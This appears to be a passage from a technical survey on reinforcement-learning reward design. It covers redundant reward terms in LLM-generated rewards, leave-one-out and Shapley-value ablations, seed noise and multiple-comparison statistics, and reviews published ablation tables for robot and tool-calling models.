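The second term was meant to encourage a steady speed, but it uses the average speed of all the simulated robots, so it rewards each robot for moving at the same speed as the others. The table shows what happens to a robot that runs 1 metre per second faster than average, using the values of k and c from each round.

| Round | k | c | Gain from first term | Loss from second term | Net change | Score |
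|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | +0.37 | 2.273 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.127 |

After the first round, robots lost reward for pulling ahead of the others, and the score collapsed. The steady-speed term was harmful in a task about running fast, but the model revised the reward three times without removing it.

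### The BIRD comparison

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that splits iterative reward design into stages and expresses each of 14 published methods as a list of settings for those stages. Methods that share a setting also share the code for it, so small programming differences don't affect the comparison.

The researchers compared six methods for generating reward functions on up to 21 tasks, including robot arms, simple simulated animals, care robots and humanoids. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Five of the methods tried eight candidates in each of five rounds, or 40 training runs per search. The sixth, CARD, generated one candidate at a time and used about a tenth as much training.

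A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several separate populations of rewards, creates new rewards by mutation and crossover, and adds one to a population only if it scores at least that population's average. On the humanoid tasks it came behind RDA, which has a model judge images of the robot instead of using the task metric. No other method consistently beat the rest. R\* therefore gained no clear advantage from inserting terms by crossover, though the comparison doesn't isolate that step.

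Additional rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. Its evidence is an excerpt from one search and measurements of the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own, but it doesn't count the terms in the rewards.

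If the suggestion is right, it is evidence that idle terms persist and that the number of terms doesn't grow steadily. A search that mostly adjusts coefficients leaves the number of terms roughly unchanged and usually keeps any idle terms from the first draft. BIRD's researchers could test this directly with data from another experiment, in which they ran Eureka with 80 candidates split in different ways, from all 80 in a single round to one in each of 80 rounds. A reward revised over 80 successive rounds has the most opportunity to collect terms, but the paper reports only the scores.

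BIRD also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. The tests covered nine tasks with five searches per setting. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the original method's scores on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each candidate by the saved version of the policy that earned the most of the candidate's own reward, since training sometimes makes a policy worse near the end;
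- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking candidates by success at the task;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

The last of these might help a model notice that an added term made no difference, though the experiment didn't examine why it worked.

Feedback on individual terms was not among the four. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the task metric. The difference may come from the tasks, since the log helped Eureka most with complicated robots such as humanoids and hands, and BIRD's nine tasks include neither. The language models were also more than three years apart, and a stronger model may benefit less from the feedback. The feedback could also have a modest benefit that did not show clearly over nine tasks.

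Starting from RDA, the researchers then changed one setting at a time and stopped after 24 attempts. The resulting method, ERA-U, ranked second overall. ERA-S, a version that ranks candidates with the benchmark's own signal, ranked first. Neither method penalises a reward for its length, and nor do any of the 30 design choices. BIRD therefore doesn't show whether asking for shorter rewards would help or hurt.

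### Near-identical candidates

Redundancy can also occur between candidates. Among the 16 rewards in one Eureka batch for a simulated ant, the URDP researchers found two with the same formula:

forward speed − 0.01 × sum of squared motor commands

The first term was called a forward velocity reward in one program and a velocity reward in the other. Both programs scored 2.012. Training the second policy wasted a run but did not lengthen the reward, because Eureka keeps only one of the two programs.

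URDP looks for such repeats before training. It compares the candidates' text, and it compares their meaning using a model that turns passages into lists of numbers. If either similarity exceeds 0.95, it groups the candidates and trains on only one of them. It also uses a numerical search program to tune the coefficients. Yang and colleagues report that, with both changes, URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best results.

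This filter does nothing about overlap inside a single reward. One of URDP's own rewards for the hand task contains three terms that all depend on the same angle θ (theta) between the object and its target:

exp(−θ) − θ + 100 if θ is below 0.05

All three are highest when the angle is zero. A filter that compares one candidate with another has no reason to object to them.

### Kinds of redundancy

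A reward term is *redundant* if removing it and retraining with the remaining terms leaves the chosen metrics unchanged within noise. Reading the code can give reasons to suspect that a term is redundant, but it can't show whether it is. Those reasons differ from term to term.

The simplest case is a *duplicate*. If two terms measure the same thing, they act as one term with a larger weight:

w₁r + w₂r = (w₁ + w₂)r

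When two terms both compute r, with weights w₁ and w₂, deleting the second still changes the reward, because the total weight on r drops from w₁ + w₂ to w₁. To keep the reward the same, the designer has to add the deleted term's weight to the remaining term's.

URDP's three angle terms only partly duplicate each other because they have different shapes. At an angle of 2 radians, the linear term increases by 1 per radian of improvement and the exponential by only 0.14, so the linear term provides most of the slope. Close to the target, the two are about equally steep, and the bonus of 100 is much larger than either. The exponential is the best candidate for removal because it never provides more than half of the slope.

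A term can also be too small to matter. One of Eureka's best rewards for opening a drawer was

1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20f) + exp(20x)

where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, f is the combined distance of its two fingers from the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open, all in metres. The task counts as done when x exceeds 0.39. At that point the third term is worth about 2,400, and the first two can't add more than 2 between them. Judged by its effective contribution at the end of training, each of the first two terms is negligible.

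At the start, however, the drawer is closed and the gripper is 30 centimetres from the handle. The first term is 0.14 and rises as the gripper approaches, while the third can't change until the arm starts moving the drawer. A policy may therefore learn the task only because of a term that contributes almost nothing after training.

*Constant* terms add the same amount c at every step. If all episodes are equally long, a constant raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so it can't affect which policy is best. But if a fall ends the episode, the constant acts as an alive bonus.

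The posture term in Eureka's humanoid reward may have mattered early in training, although GPT-4 judged that it had little impact. Episodes averaged 32 steps at the start of training and 136 at the end, probably because falls were cutting them short. At the first checkpoint, the posture term supplied 3.26 of the total reward of 4.31 per step, which gave the robot a strong incentive to stay upright. By the last checkpoint, its share was below 2%.

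*Saturated* terms are constant only over the range that matters. In its second round on the hand task, URDP produced a reward that includes

0.3 × exp(−0.1/ω)

to encourage the hand to keep the object turning. At a spin of 1 radian per second this is 0.27, and at 10 it is 0.30, so once the object turns at a moderate speed, there is almost nothing left to gain. The term still has an effect on an object that is nearly still: at 0.05 radians per second it drops to 0.04. Whether it is redundant depends on whether the policy would ever let the object stop.

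Other terms are *implied* by the rest of the reward. In the exact case, one raw value is a combination of two others, r₃ = ar₁ + br₂ + c. The weighted sum then becomes

(w₁ + aw₃)r₁ + (w₂ + bw₃)r₂ + a constant

and the third term can go if the designer adjusts the other two weights. More often the link is looser and depends on how the robot behaves. Fu and colleagues' energy penalty, for instance, was accompanied by less foot slip and lower joint speeds, although the reward didn't penalise either. A separate penalty for foot slip might have added little.

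The drawer reward shows why a looser link needs testing. A high value of the second term implies a high value of the first, because the gripper is at the handle whenever both fingers are. But only the first term helps the gripper get there, because with each finger 30 centimetres away, the second term is only 0.000006 and practically flat.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Lee and colleagues tested alongside HEPO, is a special case. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the *potential*, that scores how promising each state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

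γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding this reward never changes which policy is optimal.

The proof works because the terms cancel over an episode. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is the number of metres a robot has covered. The robot moves 1 metre in its first step and another in its second, and then the episode ends. An end state must have a potential of zero, so the three extra rewards are:

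- 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
- 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2

Their discounted sum from the start is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. A robot that never moves also gets 0. The discounted sum is always −Φ of the starting state, whatever the robot does, so shaping can't change how policies rank. If the program leaves out the final −2, the moving robot gets 1.62 more than the motionless one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

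Many progress rewards look like potential-based shaping but leave out γ. Rewarding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same as adding the proper shaping reward plus a second one:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

With γ at 0.99, a robot that has covered 10 metres gets an extra 0.1 at every step from the second part. This rewards getting further sooner, so removing the term can change which policy is best.

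Even proper shaping is redundant only in the sense that removing it leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The early rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 give the learning algorithm immediate evidence that moving forward is promising, while a reward for finishing the course might arrive hundreds of steps later. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if the potential is higher in the wrong states. Because real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, removing a shaping term can change the measured result.

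## How to measure a term's effect by removing it

A designer who suspects a term is redundant can train the robot without it and see what happens. The result needs careful interpretation because deleting a term changes the conditions under which the robot learns, and two training runs on the same reward rarely end with the same score.

### The procedure

The designer first chooses the task metric, the learning algorithm and its settings, the length of training and the test conditions, and keeps them the same throughout. The ablation then has four steps:

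1. Train several policies on the full reward, each with a different random seed, and average their scores on the task metric.
2. Set one term's weight to zero and leave the other weights alone.
3. Train the same number of new policies from scratch on the reduced reward.
4. Compare the two averages, restore the term and return to step 2 with the next one.

The difference between the averages is the term's *leave-one-out effect*:

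effect of term i = F(all) − F(all without i)

F is the average task score after training on the terms in brackets. Suppose robots trained on the running example's full reward finish 70% of courses, and robots trained without the collision term finish 55%. The collision term then has an effect of 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the robots did better without the term. The leave-one-out effect is one kind of *marginal effect*, which is the change in the task metric when a designer adds one term to a stated set of other terms, or removes it.

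If the designer sets a term's weight to zero instead of deleting its code, the program can still log the term's raw value. With a collision penalty, for example, the designer can then check whether collisions became more common. The designer has to replace a gate, or any other term that multiplies the rest, with a nonzero constant, because a zero would cancel everything it multiplies.

The comparison has to use the task metric, because the two training rewards contain different terms. The designer also has to choose that metric before seeing the results, because the choice of measure can decide whether a term looks useful. In *RuN* (2025), removing the task reward made a humanoid better at imitating human motion, but it no longer did its task. In *DiffGR00T* (2026), removing one term from the training objective changed the success rate on only one of four tasks. *Acrobotics* (2025) points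 out that some terms serve aims that a success rate doesn't capture, such as natural-looking movement. Those aims need their own measures.

Training from scratch matters because a robot that already has a skill may keep it without the term that taught it. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to catch thrown boxes and removed terms only in the second stage of training, when it could already catch 75% of throws aimed straight at it. As they note, that experiment shows which terms help the robot keep and extend the skill. A term whose removal makes no difference at that stage could still have been vital in the first.

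### Other designs and their costs

Leave-one-out tests every term against the same background, the complete set of other terms. Other designs change the background.

A designer can start from an empty reward and add terms one by one, recording the improvement at each step. The improvements sum to the total gain, but each term's improvement depends on the order in which terms are added. Testing each term alone avoids this dependence but shows little about the value of penalties. A robot trained only on a torque penalty will lie still, even if that penalty is useful in the full reward.

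Removing terms in pairs reveals which ones can substitute for each other. A *full factorial* design trains on every possible combination of terms, which gives the effect of each term under every combination of the others, but each extra term doubles the number of combinations. A *fractional factorial* design trains on a balanced selection of these combinations. This takes much less compute, but it can't always separate the effect of one term from the joint effect of others.

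The table gives the cost for a reward with 12 terms and five seeds per version.

| Design | Reward functions | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, plus the full reward | 13 | 65 |
| Adding terms in one fixed order | 13 | 65 |
| Each term alone, plus no terms | 13 | 65 |
| Single and pairwise removals, plus the full reward | 79 | 395 |
| Every subset | 4,096 | 20,480 |

Yang and colleagues needed four hours per run for their walking robot. At that rate, 65 runs would take one laptop about 11 days, and running every subset of the reward terms would take more than nine years.

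### Two terms that do the same job

The design that needs the least compute can give misleading results when two terms overlap. Suppose a reward contains terms A and B, which both encourage the robot to approach its goal. The other terms stay in place, and the scores are illustrative.

| Which of the two terms remain | Task score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.89 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

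The leave-one-out effect is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 for A and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 for B. Each term is redundant as long as the other stays, but a designer who deleted both because of these numbers would lose two-thirds of the score.

Adding the terms one at a time gives different results. If A is added first, it raises the score by 0.60, and adding B then has no effect. If B is added first, it raises the score by 0.59, and adding A then raises it by another 0.01.

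The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, settles the question of order by averaging over all possible orders. With two terms there are only two:

- A: (0.60 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.305
- B: (0.59 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.295

Together they make 0.60, the whole difference between having both terms and having neither.

For a reward with n terms, the general formula is

φᵢ = sum over every set C without i of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [F(C with i) − F(C)]

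The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the terms in C come before term i, where |C| is the number of terms in C. The second bracket is the effect of adding term i when the terms in C are already present.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the formula to measure how much each thing an agent observes contributes to its behaviour and results, but the formula works equally well with reward terms. The paper lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets. The values sum to the total gain. Two terms with equal effects on every combination get equal values, and a term that never changes the score gets zero. If a designer combines two metrics in a weighted sum, the Shapley values combine in the same way.

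Their example is a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and the third has two. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one-third. A leave-one-out test would give all three parties zero, because whichever party is removed, the other two can still pass the vote.

The two methods suit different decisions. If the designer wants to delete only A, the relevant number is 0.01, not A's Shapley value of 0.305. The Shapley value is useful for dividing up credit for the total improvement, and here it shows that A and B are important together. To find out whether both terms can be removed, the designer has to delete both and retrain.

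Jia and colleagues found a real pair like this. One reward encouraged their humanoid to follow recorded human motion, and another encouraged a human-like style of movement. Removing either one lowered the catch rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant with three seeds. When they removed both, training collapsed.

Leave-one-out can also give two terms too much credit. Suppose a robot arm needs one term to reach a drawer handle and another to pull it, and it scores 0.90 with both terms and 0.30 with only one or neither. Each term has a leave-one-out effect of 0.60, for a total of 1.20, but the two terms together improved the score by only 0.60. Their Shapley values are 0.30 each.

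Exact Shapley values for 12 terms require all 20,480 runs. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and colleagues note that researchers once computed the values for predictive models by retraining on every subset of inputs, which is infeasible with many inputs. A designer can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orderings. Ten orderings of 12 terms give a rough estimate and require at most 112 different reward functions, or 560 runs.

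### What else changes when a term goes

Setting a weight to zero has effects the designer doesn't intend, such as making the total reward larger or smaller. The change in scale alone doesn't affect which policy is best, but it can affect learning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to reward scaling. SAC, for example, adds a bonus for varied actions. If the reward shrinks, that bonus counts for more and the policy acts more randomly. To check for this, the designer can multiply the remaining weights by a common factor that restores the original scale, then train again.

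Removing a term also shifts the reward's balance toward the remaining terms. In *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025), when one reward term dropped sharply during training, the agent optimized mainly for the others, and its position and orientation errors grew. When two terms are nearly identical, the designer can add the deleted term's weight to the other, so that any remaining difference comes from the deleted term's shape rather than its weight.

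Some terms also act as an alive bonus, even if they were added for another purpose. In the running example, the robot's clumsy first steps average +0.1 once the designer adds an alive bonus of 0.2. The uprightness term contributes +0.4 to that average, so removing it lowers the average to −0.3. If a fall ends the episode, falling at once then becomes the better choice. The robot may never learn to walk, and the ablation would make it seem that rewarding good posture is essential. Replacing the uprightness term with a constant 0.4 separates the two explanations, because the robot is still rewarded for staying up but not for staying level.

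Removing a penalty has the opposite effect. Without the power penalty, the same clumsy steps average +0.6, so the robot has a stronger incentive to stay on its feet, and that incentive is unrelated to energy.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, training ten policies at each value. The test score excluded the bonus so that the comparison was fair. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. Without a bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step. A designer who had started with a bonus of 5 and tested only its removal would have compared two failures and could have concluded that the bonus hardly mattered.

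The remaining weights may also need retuning. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured how much tuning changes the score of a simulated humanoid trained with SAC to travel as far as possible. The typical score was 3,273 with default values, 5,284 after tuning only the reward weights, 4,881 after tuning only the algorithm's settings, and 6,033 after tuning both. Researchers who compare a carefully tuned full reward with an untuned reduced one could therefore easily mistake a difference in tuning for the effect of the missing term. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same mistake when researchers compare a new algorithm with an old one that they haven't tuned for the task.

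Each search for the humanoid's SAC settings used as much computing as 80 full training runs, so retuning after each of 12 removals would take the equivalent of 960. If the designer has already tuned the full reward, retuning can only help the reduced ones, so leave-one-out without retuning tends to overstate a term's value. Retuning wouldn't overturn a finding that the score didn't fall, so the designer can retune only for the terms that appear to matter.

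Dierkes and colleagues also examined reward weights over their whole range. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, combining 100 values of one reward weight with 100 values of one algorithm setting and averaging ten runs for each combination. The best weight on distance changed a lot with the settings. The best weight on tilting stayed near zero almost everywhere, so they concluded that this term was mostly irrelevant to training. Such a sweep gives stronger evidence than a single comparison, but it takes 100,000 runs per pair of parameters, which is practical only for a very simple task.

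Finally, the length of training can make faster learning look like better final performance. Suppose a robot levels off at 85% success after 4,000 rounds of training with a shaping term and after 7,000 without it. A test at 4,000 rounds would show a large effect, and a test at 8,000 would show none. Both results are correct, but the first test measures learning speed and the second measures the finished policy. Patterson and colleagues recommend checking whether the learning curve is still rising. They note that shortening training on a standard set of Atari games changes which algorithms rank highest.

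### Seed noise

An ablation can control for all of this and still give the wrong answer by chance. Jia and colleagues trained six versions of their box-catching controller that differed only by chance. Catch rates ranged from 82% to 92%, but the share of trials in which the robot's torso tilted by 38 degrees or more ranged from 1% to 72%. If a designer had tested a term meant to keep the torso upright with only one run with it and one without, they could have concluded that it helped, hurt or made no difference.

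Researchers express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*. For n runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

average ± t × s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and calculated how wide the interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval extended 90% of the mean score in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

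The number of runs needed for an ablation depends on the smallest effect the designer cares about. *What Broke & Why* (2026), the work in which Verma describes the gated reward for a search model, uses a standard formula:

runs per version = 2s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Δ (delta) is the true difference between two versions. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs, which gives the numbers below. The last row applies the same formula to the effect of term A in the duplicate example.

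| True difference (percentage points) | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 2 | 99 |
| 1 | 393 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With five runs per version and the same noise, a designer would miss a real loss of 5 points about 70% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" over five seeds is therefore weak evidence that the removed term is redundant. The confidence interval is more informative. Here it would extend about 7 points on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 7. To support a claim of redundancy, the whole interval has to fall within a range that the designer has decided is negligible.

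Comparing averages without any interval is worse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons of five-run averages on a set of Atari games had a false-positive rate above 50%.

Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the noise. If a seed starts the robot in a difficult position, both versions start there, and the effect cancels when the designer compares them run by run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten pairs to measure how much the differences vary, then calculating how many pairs the full experiment needs. Pairing may help only a little in reward ablations, because the two versions update their policies differently from the first round and soon have little in common.

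More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Testing one policy on 1,000 courses measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about language models, noting that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that fails badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case most kinds of confidence interval are too narrow and too optimistic. They usually recommend *bootstrap* intervals, which a program computes by drawing thousands of new samples from the existing runs and measuring how much the average varies. But resampling can't produce a failure that never occurred. In this example, they needed about 20 runs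 to get accurate intervals.

They are also wary of the *interquartile mean*, a popular average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. If removing a reward term meant to prevent occasional disasters makes one run in ten fail, this average will barely change.

### Testing many terms against one baseline

Removing 12 terms one at a time involves 12 comparisons. If no term had any effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 46%.

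The 12 comparisons aren't quite independent, because they all use the same runs of the full reward. If those five runs happened to go well, every term looks useful, and if they went badly, every term looks harmful. Extra runs of the full reward are therefore worthwhile. Going from five to 15 adds ten runs to the original 65 and narrows all 12 intervals by about 18%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 12 would need a p-value below 0.42%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.42%, the next at 5% divided by 11, and so on until one fails. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests limiting the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass.

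These corrections reduce false claims that a term matters, but they make false claims that a term is redundant more likely, because a stricter threshold leaves more real effects undetected. A designer who plans to delete terms should worry more about the second mistake.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

Even a precise ablation measures a term's effect for only one learning algorithm with one set of settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the learner. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid world, again with four values per reward function. The task metric was still the number of time steps without hunger, counted over all of training.

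The researchers used Q-learning to train agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each. They ranked the reward functions, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. With one reward function, agents averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99. Each average comes from 1,000 runs, so seed noise can't explain the gap.

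Changing the algorithm had similar results. Across 107 reward functions written by people, the rankings under PPO and a related algorithm called A2C had a tau of 0.25, the highest among six pairs of algorithms. Four of the other five were slightly below zero. The reward function with the largest difference averaged 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another over ten runs. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but almost half of it was luck, which is common when researchers pick out the largest of many differences. The largest effect in a leave-one-out table will probably shrink too when the runs are repeated.

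Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task in an hour. Of the 22 participants whose choices they checked for overfitting, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms than the one they submitted. More than half of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts of the grid. A common cause was that participants scored how good each situation seemed without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

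The researchers warn that removing a component of an algorithm may lower the score only because the reward was tuned with that component in place and no longer suits what is left. The same reasoning applies to reward terms, because a term may make up for a weakness in one algorithm, such as poor exploration, but be redundant in an algorithm that explores well.

The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem for robots. The experiments used one small grid world, and with only ten runs per reward function, seed noise alone would push the correlations toward zero. The metric counts every step of training, so it gives higher scores to rewards that an algorithm learns from quickly, and learning speed is likely to depend on the algorithm more than final policy quality does. The reward functions also differed in all four values at once, whereas an ablation changes one term. Many robotics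 groups use PPO with similar settings, so results may carry over between them better than between the algorithms in this study. A designer who plans to switch algorithms can check by repeating the leave-one-out runs with the new algorithm, which takes another 65 runs for 12 terms and five seeds.

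## What published reward ablations found

Most published reward ablations use far fewer than 65 training runs. Researchers often train a single policy for each term they remove, which is enough to show that a robot can't do its task without the term, but not that it does the task slightly worse.

### Eleven terms of a parkour reward

*Acrobotics* has an unusually complete leave-one-out table. The researchers trained a simulated ANYmal to cross an 18-metre obstacle course, then removed eleven reward terms one at a time and retrained. They reported the share of robots that finished the course, an adapted Barkour agility score, and the average sum of squared joint torques among robots that finished, a rough measure of effort. The agility score starts at 1 and drops for bad timing, trips and failed obstacles.

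They also trained with the full reward four times and calculated 90% prediction intervals. Another run with nothing changed should fall inside such an interval nine times out of ten. Results outside the interval are in bold.

| Term removed | Courses completed (%) | Barkour score | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (interval from four runs) | 87.3 to 100 | 0.73 to 0.97 | 14,526 to 15,990 |
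| Action rate | **0.2** | **0.00** | **16,136** |
| Torque | **1.2** | **0.00** | **31,588** |
| Collision | **44.9** | **0.43** | **17,535** |
| Foot air time | **60.2** | **0.60** | **14,314** |
| Trotting | **65.8** | **0.47** | **14,300** |
| Body angular velocity | **79.1** | **0.62** | 15,970 |
| All feet in the air | **83.4** | **0.67** | 14,899 |
| Joint error | **83.6** | 0.81 | 15,953 |
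| Torque variation | 89.5 | 0.80 | 14,996 |
| Joint acceleration | 92.0 | 0.81 | **16,677** |
| Stumbling | 92.8 | 0.85 | **16,148** |

Almost no robots finished when either the torque penalty or the action-rate penalty was removed, so neither of these similar-sounding penalties could replace the other. The researchers explain that two successive actions that push a leg the same way incur a large torque penalty but almost no action-rate penalty.

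The smaller effects are less certain. The table has 33 comparisons, so about three would fall outside a 90% interval even if no term mattered. Twenty-two did, so most of the effects are probably real, but a small one, such as a completion rate of 83.6% against a lower limit of 87.3%, could easily be due to chance. If the four reference runs were unusually alike, every interval is also too narrow.

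The researchers compared policies after 5,000 rounds of training, although they trained their final policy for 20,000. Some of the terms may therefore speed up learning without improving the finished policy.

Torque variation is the only term whose removal left all three measures inside their intervals. Removing the joint-acceleration or stumbling penalty didn't lower the completion rate, but the robots used more torque. The paper's text also reports that removing torque variation had a significant effect on torque, but the torque without that term was 14,996, which is well inside the interval.

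### Does a small coefficient explain a small effect?

The researchers suggest that the torque-variation penalty made little difference because its coefficient is one-millionth of the action-rate penalty's. They give the same reason for the joint-acceleration penalty, whose coefficient is 2.5 times the torque-variation penalty's. But the coefficients multiply different quantities, so a comparison has to use each term's effective contribution to the reward.

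Suppose the torque at each of the twelve joints changes by 20 newton-metres from one step to the next, and each network output changes by 0.3. If both penalties are sums of squares, the raw values are 4,800 for torque variation and 1.08 for action rate. After weighting, the action-rate penalty is about 225 times as large as the torque-variation penalty, so the explanation is plausible for torque variation.

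The coefficient for joint acceleration can't show on its own whether that penalty is larger or smaller than the action-rate penalty. It is 400,000 times smaller than the action-rate coefficient, but in the earlier example of twelve accelerating joints, the raw value was 1.92 million, which makes the weighted penalty more than four times as large as the action-rate penalty. If the joints change speed by only a tenth as much, it falls to about 4% of the action-rate penalty. Logging the raw values during training could show which case applies.

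Overlap between penalties could also explain the small effects. The action-rate penalty already discourages the sudden commands that make torque jump, and the torque penalty already limits acceleration. The table includes a partial test of the first overlap. When the researchers removed the action-rate penalty but kept the torque-variation penalty, nearly every robot failed, so at its existing coefficient the torque-variation penalty can't replace the action-rate penalty. Retraining with a much larger coefficient would show whether a stronger torque-variation penalty could.

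### Effects that depend on the metric

*RuN* trained a humanoid to follow speed commands while moving like a person. A separate model generates a natural-looking reference motion, and the policy adds corrections to it. One reward term compares the robot's joint positions with the reference, another compares joint speeds, and the task reward scores how well the robot follows commands. The table shows the effect of removing each one. Lower is better in every column, and the first column measures the distance between the robot's movements and recorded human movements.

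| Removed | Distance from human motion | Joint position error | Joint speed error | Error in following speed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.875 | 3.83 | 36.8 | 0.287 |
| Joint-position reward | 4.059 | 8.71 | 50.5 | 0.292 |
| Joint-speed reward | 1.027 | 4.57 | 46.7 | 0.296 |
| Task reward | 0.954 | 3.89 | 37.0 | 1.687 |

The joint-position reward is the most important of the three when judged by the first column, though it appears redundant when judged by the last column alone. By contrast, removing the task reward makes the error in following commands almost six times as large but barely changes the imitation measures.

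Removing the task reward made all three imitation measures in the paper's table slightly worse, by 9%, 1.4% and 0.6%, although the paper's text describes a clear improvement. The paper gives one figure per version with no spread between runs, so the safest reading is that imitation stayed about the same. The imitation terms compare only the joints, and a robot can move its joints correctly without travelling at the commanded speed.

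Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, found a similar split in language models that call software tools. Their reward has five terms:

- validity, for calls that are well formed and run without errors;
- coverage, for completing every required step in the right order;
- efficiency, a penalty for making too many calls;
- tool name, for choosing the right tools;
- argument value, for filling in the right details.

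They set each weight to zero in turn and retrained a 4-billion-parameter model. In a sixth version, they kept the efficiency penalty but removed its slack, which normally lets the model make about 50% more calls than the reference solution before the penalty starts. The table gives scores on BFCL Multi-Turn (sequences of calls), τ²-bench (simulated customer service conversations) and T-Eval (separate skills such as planning).

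| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| No tool name | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No argument value | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Efficiency without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Removing the argument-value term lowered the τ²-bench score by 4.2 points before rounding and raised the BFCL score by 1.6. In describing the reward, Abdelaziz and colleagues write that this term improves all three benchmarks, which the BFCL result contradicts. They suggest that without the term, the model goes back to making calls more aggressively. Counting the calls each version makes would test that.

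The paper describes the tool-name term and the slack in the efficiency penalty as the most important parts of the reward, because removing either one lowers the three benchmark scores by a total of about nine points. That ranking counts a point on each benchmark equally. A company building a customer service agent might care mostly about τ²-bench, where the argument-value term matters most and the model did better without the validity term.

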